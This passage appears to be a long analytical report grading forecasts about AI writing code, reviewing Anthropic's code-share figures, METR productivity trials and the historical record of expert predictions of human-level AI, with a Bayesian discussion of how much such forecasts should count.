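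The figure of more than 90% for September comes from the amended prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, and Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) also gives it. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) dates the filing to November 2. Investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus, which makes this better evidence than an interview. But it is still Anthropic's own count, and "contributions" may not mean quite the same as merged lines.

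By the company's figures, AI's share of the code passed 90% between 14 and 18 months after the prediction, which was eight to twelve months after Amodei's window ended. It took three to four times as long as the window's midpoint of four and a half months. The true date could be a little earlier, because the May count was conservative. In March 2026, when Amodei had predicted that AI might be writing "essentially all" of the code, the share was probably around 80%.

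Amodei's prediction about Anthropic was off by roughly a year, much less than Herbert Simon's prediction for 1985, which was off by decades. But Amodei was forecasting only a few months ahead, about his own company, with data that outsiders didn't have, so he should have done better. Still, anyone who heard his prediction in 2025 and concluded that nothing of the kind would happen for years made a larger mistake than he did.

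### The share everywhere else

The broad reading did much worse. When the six-month deadline arrived in September 2025, The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. Asking a chatbot to average surveys is a weak method, but the estimate was so far below 90% that even a large error would not make the prediction correct.

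Published measurements from around that time agree with the lower figure. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI wrote about 30% of the company's code, and Salesforce gave a similar number. Nolan also cites a January 2026 study in *Science* that found AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions that American programmers put on GitHub, and less in other countries. In February 2026, METR (2026) put Claude Code's share of all GitHub commits (saved sets of changes) at about 4%, though this counts only one tool.

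The *Science* study is the latest direct measurement across many programmers, but it is already old. GitHub's traffic gives an indirect clue to what has happened since. According to Anthropic, the site received about one billion commits in 2025, or some 19 million a week. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week. If people had kept making commits by hand at the 2025 rate and AI had made the rest, AI would have accounted for about 93% of commits.

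That calculation is crude, and nobody has yet made a proper measurement. Some of the growth may have come from new human programmers or automated scripts, and an agent may save its work in many small commits where a person would make one large one. Much of the world's commercial code is also not on GitHub. Still, it is hard to think of anything except AI that could multiply the traffic fourteenfold in a year. So the broad reading clearly failed by its deadline, but it may have come true about nine months later, at least for commits on GitHub.

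The technology writer John Gruber, who had saved Amodei's prediction to make fun of it a year later, came to a similar view. When the year was up, he wrote in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that AI might well be generating more than 90% of new lines of code. But he thought Amodei had missed how this would happen. People were using AI to make apps and services that nobody would otherwise have written, and programmers might still be writing about as much code by hand as they had the year before.

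### Why the share of code is a poor measure of automation

Gruber's point shows why AI's share of the code is a poor measure of how much programming it has automated. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines a day by hand, then starts using an AI agent that adds 900 lines a day of extra tests, charts and small tools. AI now writes 90% of the code but has not taken over any of the programmer's old work. A second programmer, who also wrote 100 lines a day, hands 90 of them over to AI and spends the time saved on something else. AI's share is again 90%, but this time it has automated most of the programmer's coding.

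Anthropic's numbers suggest that a lot of the increase is of the first kind. In the third quarter of 2026, its engineers contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Europa Press. If they had kept typing as much as they did in 2024, their share would still have shrunk to about 2%. Assuming that both figures count lines, the 10% that Claude didn't write is about 4.5 times as much code as the engineers contributed in 2024. Engineers who rely on Claude for most of their code are unlikely to type that much more than they used to, so most of that 10% must be automatically generated code of the kind Anthropic described in May.

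The share also depends on what people count, as the gap between 50% and nearly 90% in October 2025 showed. And it can rise for reasons that have little to do with usefulness. Redwood Research pointed out that staff at an AI company may use AI as much as possible to test the product and learn to work with it, even when that isn't the quickest way.

A 90% share also doesn't make engineers ten times as fast, because writing code was only part of their job. DeepTech深科技's *MIT追踪10万名开发者，揭示了AI编程的转化真相* (2026) reports that before AI assistants, programmers spent 40% to 60% of their effort on boilerplate code, debugging and similar work. By Brooks's formula, eliminating all of that work would multiply an engineer's output by at most 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, if it took 40% of their effort, and 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, if it took 60%.

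### How much more programmers get done

Measured output per engineer has risen sharply. At Anthropic, the lines of code merged per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began climbing in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company said this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

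One quarter later the figure had risen from 8 to more than 45. If it measured useful output, engineers would have become over five times as productive in three months, which is hard to believe. Part of the jump may come from the wording, since the earlier figure describes "the typical engineer" and the later one is an average, which a few very heavy users can pull up. Huamani reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic by August, and some engineers presumably direct far more of them than others.

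Anthropic's staff give a much lower estimate of their own gain. In March 2026, the company asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with its newest model than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic found this plausible but thought the true figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have considered the question carefully.

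Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the real gain in research output from the eightfold rise in the amount of code. He made the strong assumption that each line was as good and as concise as before, and applied several standard economic models of how coding and other work combine. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done, though none implied eight times as much research. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

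The disagreement depends largely on whether a line of code is still as valuable as it used to be. Redwood Research had guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of the code, because AI makes it so easy to produce code of little value. A reader of its article expected at least a fourfold gain, objecting that good companies hold engineers responsible for whatever they merge, so quality would have to fall a long way for the gain to be as small as Redwood guessed. Anthropic's employees don't fully agree about quality, but many thought that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal to it by mid-2026. If that is right, the objection has become stronger. But code can be correct and readable and still have little value, as one would expect of programs that nobody bothered to write when writing them took more work.

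### METR's trials

People's impressions of their own speed are unreliable, so METR ran randomized trials. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had substantially overestimated how much AI would help them.

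This result established that a skilled programmer can feel faster with AI tools while actually taking longer. Many people have quoted it as evidence that AI coding tools don't work, but it concerned a small group of experts using the tools of early 2025 in code they already knew thoroughly, which is close to the hardest case for an assistant.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, and whether they could use AI was again decided at random for each task. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change, and an 18% cut in time amounts to only about 22% more work per hour.

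METR does not trust these numbers, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

For example, a developer might have nine tasks that take two hours each by hand, and one that takes twenty. AI saves 10% of the time on each of the nine and cuts the long task to two hours. If the developer submits only the nine, the measured saving in the trial is 10%. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to about 18, more than doubling the developer's speed.

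METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part, and it had trouble measuring time when developers did other work while an agent ran. It concluded that the true gain was probably larger than the trial showed, but that the data were very weak evidence of how much larger. The selection problem will get worse as AI improves, because the developers who would lose the most by working without it are the ones who decline to take part.

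Surveys avoid this problem, but they again rely on people's own estimates. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. At the median, they reported working three times as fast, while their estimates of the change in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. For March 2025, they estimated a gain in value of 1.3 times, but METR's first trial, which was under way then, found that experienced developers were slower with AI. The two groups were different, but the comparison is a good reason to discount the survey's figures somewhat.

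Even if everybody answers accurately, the gain in speed can differ from the gain in value. In "Task Substitution and Uplift", a May 2026 article, METR distinguished the gain on the tasks people used to do, the gain on the tasks they do now, and the gain in value. If a programmer uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken ten, the programmer is ten times as fast on this new task. But the dashboard was worth only two hours of work, which is why it didn't exist before. The gain in value is therefore twofold, and the gain on the programmer's old tasks might be very small.

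METR's newest design compares people using different AI models, instead of comparing AI-assisted work with unaided work as before. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had eight hours to speed up the same script, which gives an AI model additional training. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times from the newer model alone. Giving everyone the same task prevents people from holding work back. But speeding up a program against a clear target is one of the things AI does best, so the gain on ordinary work could well be smaller.

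None of these methods gives a figure that a forecaster could safely extrapolate. A range of about 1.4 to 4 times seems the most believable for early 2026, with Anthropic's staff toward the top and ordinary technical workers toward the bottom. Both ends are based on people's own estimates, and models have improved since then.

### From code to finished software

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that coding assistants and agents both made coding more productive, but software output rose by less than coding productivity because, with agents, work piled up at code review, where colleagues check each change. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision. The study used 300 million records of work at 718 companies, including code changes, task lists and calendars. It compared how work changed at companies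 that had just adopted AI tools with how it changed at companies that had not yet done so.

A study at MIT of about 100,000 developers seems to have found an even wider gap. According to DeepTech深科技, the amount of code rose 17-fold, but the amount of software rose by only about 30%. Anthropic has the same bottleneck, and now has Claude read every proposed change before anyone can merge it. The company tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs that engineers had missed and that later caused failures of the claude.ai website.

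### Other predictions with dates

When Redwood Research graded Amodei's prediction in October 2025, it estimated that AI would reach 90% of Anthropic's code between December 2025 and June 2026, 9 to 15 months after the original prediction. AI's share of merged lines was above 80% in May 2026 and its share of contributions was above 90% in September, so the estimate was either right or a few months too early. If it was too early, even a skeptic of Amodei's prediction was slightly optimistic. Redwood Research had the advantage of forecasting seven months after Amodei, when AI's share was already about half.

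Its guess that such a share would make engineers less than twice as productive looks too low for Anthropic, going by the staff survey and Kwa's calculation. It could still be right for programmers elsewhere.

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish, according to Nolan. That would mean much more than writing a share of the code, and the twelve months end in January 2027. The nearest published measure is the 26% of Anthropic's model research and development that Claude was leading in August, though that covers more than software engineering. People and Claude did about 90% of that work in what the company calls collaboration, where Claude takes on large pieces under close human direction. With a month to go, the prediction will probably miss for the industry as a whole, though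 a strict grader couldn't mark it wrong because Amodei again said "may".

Cherny predicted that same month that most of the industry would see shares like Anthropic's "in the coming months", with some companies taking longer. The prediction can't be scored because it has no date, but the growth in GitHub's traffic suggests that Cherny was right about the direction.

### What programmers still do

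AI agents now do almost all the work on some programming tasks. In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software, which made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer who chose the problem and supervised the work estimated that a person would have needed four years, because fixing other people's bugs means keeping a lot of unfamiliar code in mind. For that reason nobody would have done it by hand, so the company got fixes it would otherwise have gone without, rather than saving four years of wages.

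In his March 2025 interview, Amodei said that once AI wrote 90% of the code, programmers would still have to specify the conditions, decide what app to make and how to design it, fit new code together with existing code, and judge whether a design was secure. He called these tasks "little islands" and predicted that AI would eventually take them over too.

The programming work left to people has been shrinking unevenly. AI now does most of the work on existing code, as the 800 fixes show. It is also taking over the search for security weaknesses. Within weeks, an Anthropic model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and people could not repair them fast enough. Deciding what to make is still mostly a human job. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of Claude Code sessions, found that in a typical session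 people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

Knowing how to program matters less for producing software than it did. People in every major occupation got working code, and Cherny's team now hires mostly generalists. But the more someone knew about the subject of the work, the more Claude accomplished with each instruction. As COBOL's designers had hoped, an accountant who understands payroll can now get a payroll program by describing it in English, but still has to notice if the program gets overtime wrong.

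Checking AI-written code has become a large part of a programmer's job. Cherny submitted 27 sets of changes in a single day, all written by Claude, or about one every 18 minutes over an eight-hour day. Nobody can study much code in that time, and AI still makes what the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called "subtle conceptual errors", which a quick look often misses. On the most open-ended tasks at Anthropic, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier, as judged by another copy of Claude. In the remaining sessions, Claude either needed a person to correct it or did not clearly succeed.

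## The view that repeated failure should count against near-term dates

Dario Amodei's forecast about code at Anthropic came true roughly a year late. Forecasts that machines would match human intelligence have missed by decades, and some of the worst came from people who knew the field better than almost anyone. Many observers conclude that a new near-term date deserves little or no weight, whoever gives it. That conclusion is reasonable, though the record behind it is more limited than people usually suppose. A few observers treat such a date as a reason to think human-level AI is further off than they would otherwise have guessed, but that requires an extra premise that nobody has established.

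### Reasons to distrust the experts

In 1957 Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. A computer first beat a reigning chess champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after their deadline. The statistician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that by 1978 machines would be designing better machines and working on the hardest problems in science. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Luke Muehlhauser collected these predictions for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), consulting many of the original publications.

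Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, drew on psychological research into when experts judge well, which may help explain why these capable people predicted so badly. Experts do well when they repeat the same task, can break a problem into parts and analyze it objectively, and, above all, quickly find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster who gives the chance of rain tomorrow finds out within a day and can improve. Someone who predicted in 1965 that human-level AI would arrive by 1985 had to wait twenty years, and by then was probably close to retirement. Armstrong and Sotala list ten conditions and thought AI timelines clearly met only one, which is that people expect some errors.

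Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish between progress that comes from hard work and progress that depends on new ideas. People can forecast hard work tolerably well. Release dates for video games are often too optimistic but rarely absurd, even though making a game takes a good deal of creativity. New ideas are harder to forecast. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859, whose age they took as a hint that nobody was about to solve it. The proof came in November 2026, with AI, fourteen years after they wrote. If human-level AI depends on new ideas, its date is even harder to guess, because people working on the Riemann hypothesis at least knew exactly what they were trying to prove.

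Another explanation is that early success raises people's expectations too far. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus found the same pattern in every branch of the field: "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". In chess, a program at Los Alamos beat a weak player on a six-by-six board. Nine years later, according to Dreyfus, machines had improved only enough to play badly on a full-sized board. Simon and Newell's chess program, written with J. C. Shaw, lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. In geometry, Herbert Gelernter's program proved some school theorems. Gelernter wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but they were not doing so in 1963.

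Translation was the most expensive case. A working mechanical dictionary existed by 1954, and five US government agencies then spent about $16 million over ten years trying to progress from that to good translation. Dreyfus quotes the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who explained that researchers had believed a working system was close because they solved a large number of problems in the first year, but these were the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard. Someone who has solved 90 problems out of 100 in a year will naturally expect to finish soon, but the count is misleading if the last ten are each a thousand times harder. A 1982 article in *Fortune*, which Muehlhauser quotes, called this mistake the "first-step fallacy", in which people see a simple system work and assume that a useful thinking machine will follow.

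Dreyfus also had a theory of why the remaining problems were hard. People can be dimly aware of things at the edge of their attention, tell what is essential in a situation from what is accidental, and cope with ambiguity without listing every possible meaning. The programs of the 1960s did none of this. They followed explicit rules through long lists of possibilities, and Dreyfus thought they would fail at any task that depended on these abilities.

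AI researchers were furious. Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, drafted a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter defending Simon against the charge of keeping quiet about the difficulties. But Muehlhauser, who had expected to side with the researchers, read the original report and concluded that Dreyfus had been largely right about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reached a similar conclusion. It compared Dreyfus with the scientists who had proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI research got its name, and found that Dreyfus was right even though the scientists should have been the more reliable forecasters by every reasonable test.

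Dreyfus was less accurate about what would come next. He wrote that further progress on the hard tasks would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". Neural networks eventually handled translation and ordinary conversation, but they run on much the same sort of digital computer, programmed by a different method. Muehlhauser points out that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the techniques of the day. On that reading, his prediction was a good one. But a reader who took him literally in 1965 would have wrongly ruled out the approach that worked.

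The last reason for distrust is that predicting near dates helps researchers get funding. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Even if nobody exaggerates, the forecasts that reach the public will be too early on average. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, gives the example of ten people who write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, while those who expect it later have no reason to, so a reader of all ten books would find only early dates. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys, where people answer whether or not they have anything exciting to say, and estimated this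 effect at less than a decade.

### Two people who hold the view today

In his January 2026 essay *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport applies the argument to the current industry. A year earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produced. Newport agreed that agents had become impressive at programming but found nothing comparable for other kinds of work. In one test, OpenAI's agent spent fourteen minutes failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu on a real estate website. He concluded that there had been enough predictions and that he was "done reacting to hypotheticals propped up by vibes."

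Newport's criticism of the products of 2025 was fair, although Altman, like Amodei, had hedged with "may". Newport also said that nobody knew how to build a digital employee, a claim that was soon outdated. By August 2026, Claude was leading a quarter of Anthropic's model research, which is much more than filling in forms, though still a long way from taking over any office job.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI since 1976 (not the Frederick Brooks who wrote *No Silver Bullet*), offers a more patient version of this view in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026). In 2018 he published predictions with dates for self-driving cars, robots and spaceflight, and he has graded them every year since. He thinks people confuse the speeds of different processes. A research idea can spread in months and hype can spread even faster, but a technology takes much longer to come into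 wide use, and longer still to change an economy. Many readers in 2018 thought he was very pessimistic, but by his own scoring he was slightly too optimistic.

This record is better than most forecasters', but the form of the predictions helped. Many of them give a year before which something will not happen, so they cannot be wrong if it happens late. Someone who had answered "no earlier than 2100" for every item would have scored even better on the items that have not happened. Rodney Brooks also grades himself, and he has a special category for achievements that look like what he said would take longer but differ from what companies had promised, such as robot taxis that still get help from remote staff.

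His remaining dates are also mostly about robots. In mid-2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* kept Brooks's forecast that no robot before 2048 will seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog. That could be right even if AI can do virtually every cognitive task by 2035, because such a robot needs a body that works in a cluttered house. Brooks also admitted that he "got sucked into the hype" about people living on Mars, which suggests that even professional skeptics have trouble ignoring other people's dates.

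### The 95 predictions

The usual evidence that experts have always said AI is about twenty years away comes from Armstrong and Sotala. They used predictions that two other researchers had collected from the literature for the Singularity Institute, an organization concerned with the risks of advanced AI that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of the 257 predictions, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong converted each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, so "between 2010 and 2030" became 2020.

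The paper attributes 62 predictions to experts, and 21 of these (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 predictions from non-experts (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed were distributed much like the other two groups. Armstrong and Sotala therefore concluded that expertise added nothing and that recent forecasts probably had the same faults as the old ones. They also tested the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying of old age. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

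Armstrong and Sotala's (2012) comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the public spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. Eight columns recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date, and 62 predictions were marked in the one called "expert authority". That column appears to cover experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. An AI researcher who gave reasons for a date therefore counted as a non-expert. Sotala agreed that this had probably happened.

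Good, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks were each classed as experts in one entry and non-experts in another. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, a magazine journalist, counted as an expert. It isn't very surprising that groups sorted this way gave similar dates.

AI Impacts had meanwhile cleaned up the data. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the group removed duplicates, repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, surveys that the original dataset counted as single predictions, and some entries that were not about general AI. It also added a few missing predictions, for a total of 65, and sorted the forecasters into people working specifically on AGI, other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else. Armstrong used these groups to redo his analysis.

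| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, forecasts since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups differ by a lot, though some are tiny (six futurists and six people in the "everyone else" group since 2000). AGI researchers gave clearly earlier dates than other AI researchers, and outsiders gave the latest dates. People who think human-level AI is close are more likely to work on it, so the AGI researchers' earlier dates don't show that they are better forecasters. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that this selection makes the collected forecasts too early by on the order of decades.

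The cluster is weaker, but Armstrong still saw a tendency in every group except the outsiders to name dates 10 to 25 years ahead. Only about a quarter of ordinary AI researchers did so. Experts' dates still commonly differ by fifty years, so most of those dates must be badly wrong. The argument about feedback does not depend on the spreadsheet.

The comparison with failed predictions had a separate flaw, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains. Suppose thirty people make forecasts in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, and each time ten say AI will take 10 years, ten say 20 and ten say 30. By the end of 2010, with no AI, all the forecasts from 1980 have failed, along with the 10-year and 20-year forecasts from 1990 and the 10-year forecasts from 2000. The failures are thirty 10-year forecasts, twenty 20-year forecasts and ten 30-year forecasts,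 although the full set has thirty of each. The failed forecasts are shorter on average than the full set, even though people's forecasting habits never changed. If failed forecasts have the same distribution as all forecasts, as Armstrong and Sotala found, people's habits must have changed over time, which is nearly the opposite of what the two researchers inferred.

AI Impacts then compared earlier and later forecasts directly, and the results give the skeptics more support. Forecasts from before and after 2000 put AI about equally far ahead. The main exception is a set of six from before 1980, all of which put AI closer than the whole collection's median of 30 years. If these six had come from the same distribution as the rest, the chance of all of them falling below the median would have been one half to the sixth power, or 1.6%. The earliest public forecasters were unusually optimistic,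 but there were only six of them.

Forecasts that stay twenty years away while twenty years go by suggest that people are repeating a comfortable number and ignoring what has happened in the meantime, although a sensible forecaster can produce the same pattern. Suppose the chance of human-level AI arriving in any given year is 3.4%, and nobody learns anything that would change this figure. The median date is then about twenty years away, and after a decade without human-level AI, it is still about twenty years away.

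### The early quotations in context

Many accounts of AI's failed promises use the same few quotations. Muehlhauser checked them, and they don't all hold up equally well.

The most famous of these predictions is Simon's 1960 statement that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that the statement was a forecast of human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face service. This seems too generous to Simon, since people would have a comparative advantage in some work even if machines were better at all of it, as with the bookkeepers and stenographers. His statement was still a forecast of what machines could do by 1980, and it was wrong.

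The quotation from Minsky is much less reliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine printed an article by Darrach, the journalist whom the spreadsheet had treated as an expert. It quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bertram Raphael, who had worked on the Stanford robot in the article, said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context and that Darrach had described demonstrations he never saw. The article misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

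Minsky's denial doesn't prove the quotation false, since people do regret what they tell journalists. But it shouldn't be the main evidence when there are better examples. In 1961 Minsky said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 at the time and died in 2016 without seeing it happen. His 1967 forecast, that the problem would be substantially solved within a generation, is in his own book and also failed, on any normal reading of "a generation".

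Good is the clearest case of a date that kept moving.

| Year of forecast | Good's date for a machine that could improve on itself or surpass people |
|---|---|
| 1959 | About 1979, with a range of roughly 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | 1978 |
| 1965 | More likely than not before the end of the century |
| 1970 | About 1994, give or take ten years |

The first row is calculated from Good's formula, which was twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". Between 1959 and 1970, the central date moved about fifteen years later, so Good expected a longer wait in 1970 than in 1959. Good did attach error bars to two of these dates and described the 1962 one as a guess. That same year, he correctly tied programming in ordinary language to good machine translation. He seems to have understood what the problem depended on much better than how long it would take.

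Not everyone in the field was optimistic. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant at Dartmouth, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all. At a panel in 1961, Minsky offered to bet on what computers would eventually be able to read. John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, who had begun by saying he was no expert on computers, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Muehlhauser thinks that a researcher who had spent about a week studying the field in the 1960s would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce than to Simon and Minsky. That is somewhat encouraging for anyone trying to judge today's forecasts, though he admits that his conclusion is easy to reach with hindsight.

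The optimism also ended sooner than is commonly claimed. Muehlhauser places its peak between 1956 and 1973. After that, most researchers had learned how hard the problem was, and few spoke of human-level AI as likely within a couple of decades. The excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. The collection contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth in computing power, and none had much to do with expert systems.

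The rest of the collection comes from few sources. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts into 5 by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, 23 from interviews Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012, and 29 others. These add up to 75. Overlap between the categories can't explain the excess, because "other" by definition excludes the rest. The 29 should probably be 19, since the first three categories total 46, or 71% of 65, which agrees with his statement that they cover about 70% of the forecasts.

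We can learn a good deal from the collection about one community's published opinions, but not very much about what experts as a whole believed. MIRI paid for the search, most of the Kruel interviews appeared on a website that MIRI had created, and one of MIRI's founders was among the futurists on the mailing lists. Researchers who had searched among specialists in machine learning, for example, might have found quite different dates.

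The best early evidence of what researchers expected is a 1972 poll that asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field how long it would take to build a computer system with adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding). AI Impacts observes that the poll seems to have offered only a few options, with none between 20 and 50 years, so some people who chose 50 might have preferred 35.

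The fifty years ran out in 2022 without human-level AI, so the largest group in the poll was right, and a clear majority had avoided the field's famous near dates. The original collection of 95 predictions counted the entire poll as one entry, the same weight it gave to a single sentence in a magazine. In *Michie and overoptimism*, a post named after the British researcher who published the poll, Grace (2015) notes that the poll's median was further away than those of almost all later surveys. AI researchers have not said "twenty years" every year since Dartmouth.

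### What a bad record does to a probability

Suppose that someone has other grounds for giving human-level AI a 15% chance of arriving within 15 years, and then hears an expert say that it will. Bayes' rule says how far to change the 15%. Call the starting probability *p*. Let *a* be the chance that the expert would say this if it were true, and *b* the chance that the expert would say it if it were false. The new probability is

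*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

If experts say "within 15 years" 60% of the time whether or not it is true, then *a* and *b* are both 0.6. The result is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.51), or 15%, which is the starting probability. The probability stays the same whenever *a* and *b* are equal, so such predictions are not evidence for or against a near-term date.

Getting below 15% requires the further premise that *a* is smaller than *b*, meaning that experts are *less* likely to name a near date when AI really is near than when it is not. If *a* is 40% and *b* is 60%, the probability falls to about 10.5%. For it to fall to 5%, experts would have to be more than three times as likely to name a near date when it was wrong as when it was right.

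The historical record can't show this, because every forecast of "within 15 years" that is old enough to check was made when AI was more than 15 years away. We can therefore use the record to estimate *b* but not *a*. The 1972 poll suggests that about 27% of specialists will say "within 20 years" when it is false. Nobody knows what share would have said it if it had been true, but it would be odd if that share were lower. If it were twice as high, hearing one such specialist should raise a 15% chance of AI within 20 years to about 26%.

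Hype doesn't supply the missing premise, because a company that wants investors gains from announcing a near date whether or not the date is right. This incentive raises both *a* and *b*, which makes the announcement less informative but doesn't make it evidence against a near date.

The first-step fallacy is a better candidate. If researchers are most confident just after their first easy successes, before they have met the hard problems, then a burst of near dates might be a sign that the field doesn't yet know how hard its problems are. The record partly fits this. Optimism peaked in the first fifteen years or so, and the people polled in 1972, who had met some of the difficulties, were much more cautious. But near dates would make near-term success less probable only if experts grew more cautious still as they came close to succeeding. That seems unlikely, and there is no case to test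 it on. Today's researchers can also point out that AI now does well at translation and programming, two of the tasks on which the early optimists failed.

Bias calls for a different correction. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (AI Impacts, 2015) roughly estimates that forecasts from groups of people selected for optimism run about twenty years early. If so, "15 years" from one of these optimists means something like 35, and anyone who took the 15 at face value should move the date back. But a forecast with a steady bias is still informative, just as a clock that is always ten minutes fast can be used to tell the time. AI Impacts judged forecasts of human-level AI to be less reliable than many other kinds but still potentially fairly informative.

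The skeptics' best reply is that hardly anyone's estimate is independent of expert predictions. Most people get their idea of when AI will arrive from the experts and company leaders whose record is in question. A person might begin with a 15% estimate that AI will arrive within 15 years, and assume that experts say "within 15 years" 80% of the time when it is true and 20% when it is false. Hearing an expert say it would raise the estimate to 41%. On learning that experts say it 80% of the time either way, the person should return to 15%. The bad record lowers the estimate by 26 points, without assuming that experts are wrong more often than chance.

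This seems right, and it may be what most people who hold the view have in mind. It also fits Newport's advice to stop reacting to predictions, as long as people don't then assume that nothing will happen. A 15% chance of human-level AI within 15 years would still be a very good reason to prepare. The years that have passed without human-level AI are separate evidence, which someone could use without knowing that anybody had ever made a forecast. The reply applies only to confidence based on expert opinion. Someone whose estimate rests on measurements of what AI systems can do would have no reason to change it on learning that Simon was wrong in 1960.

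## The view that forecasts from measured trends deserve more trust than old guesses

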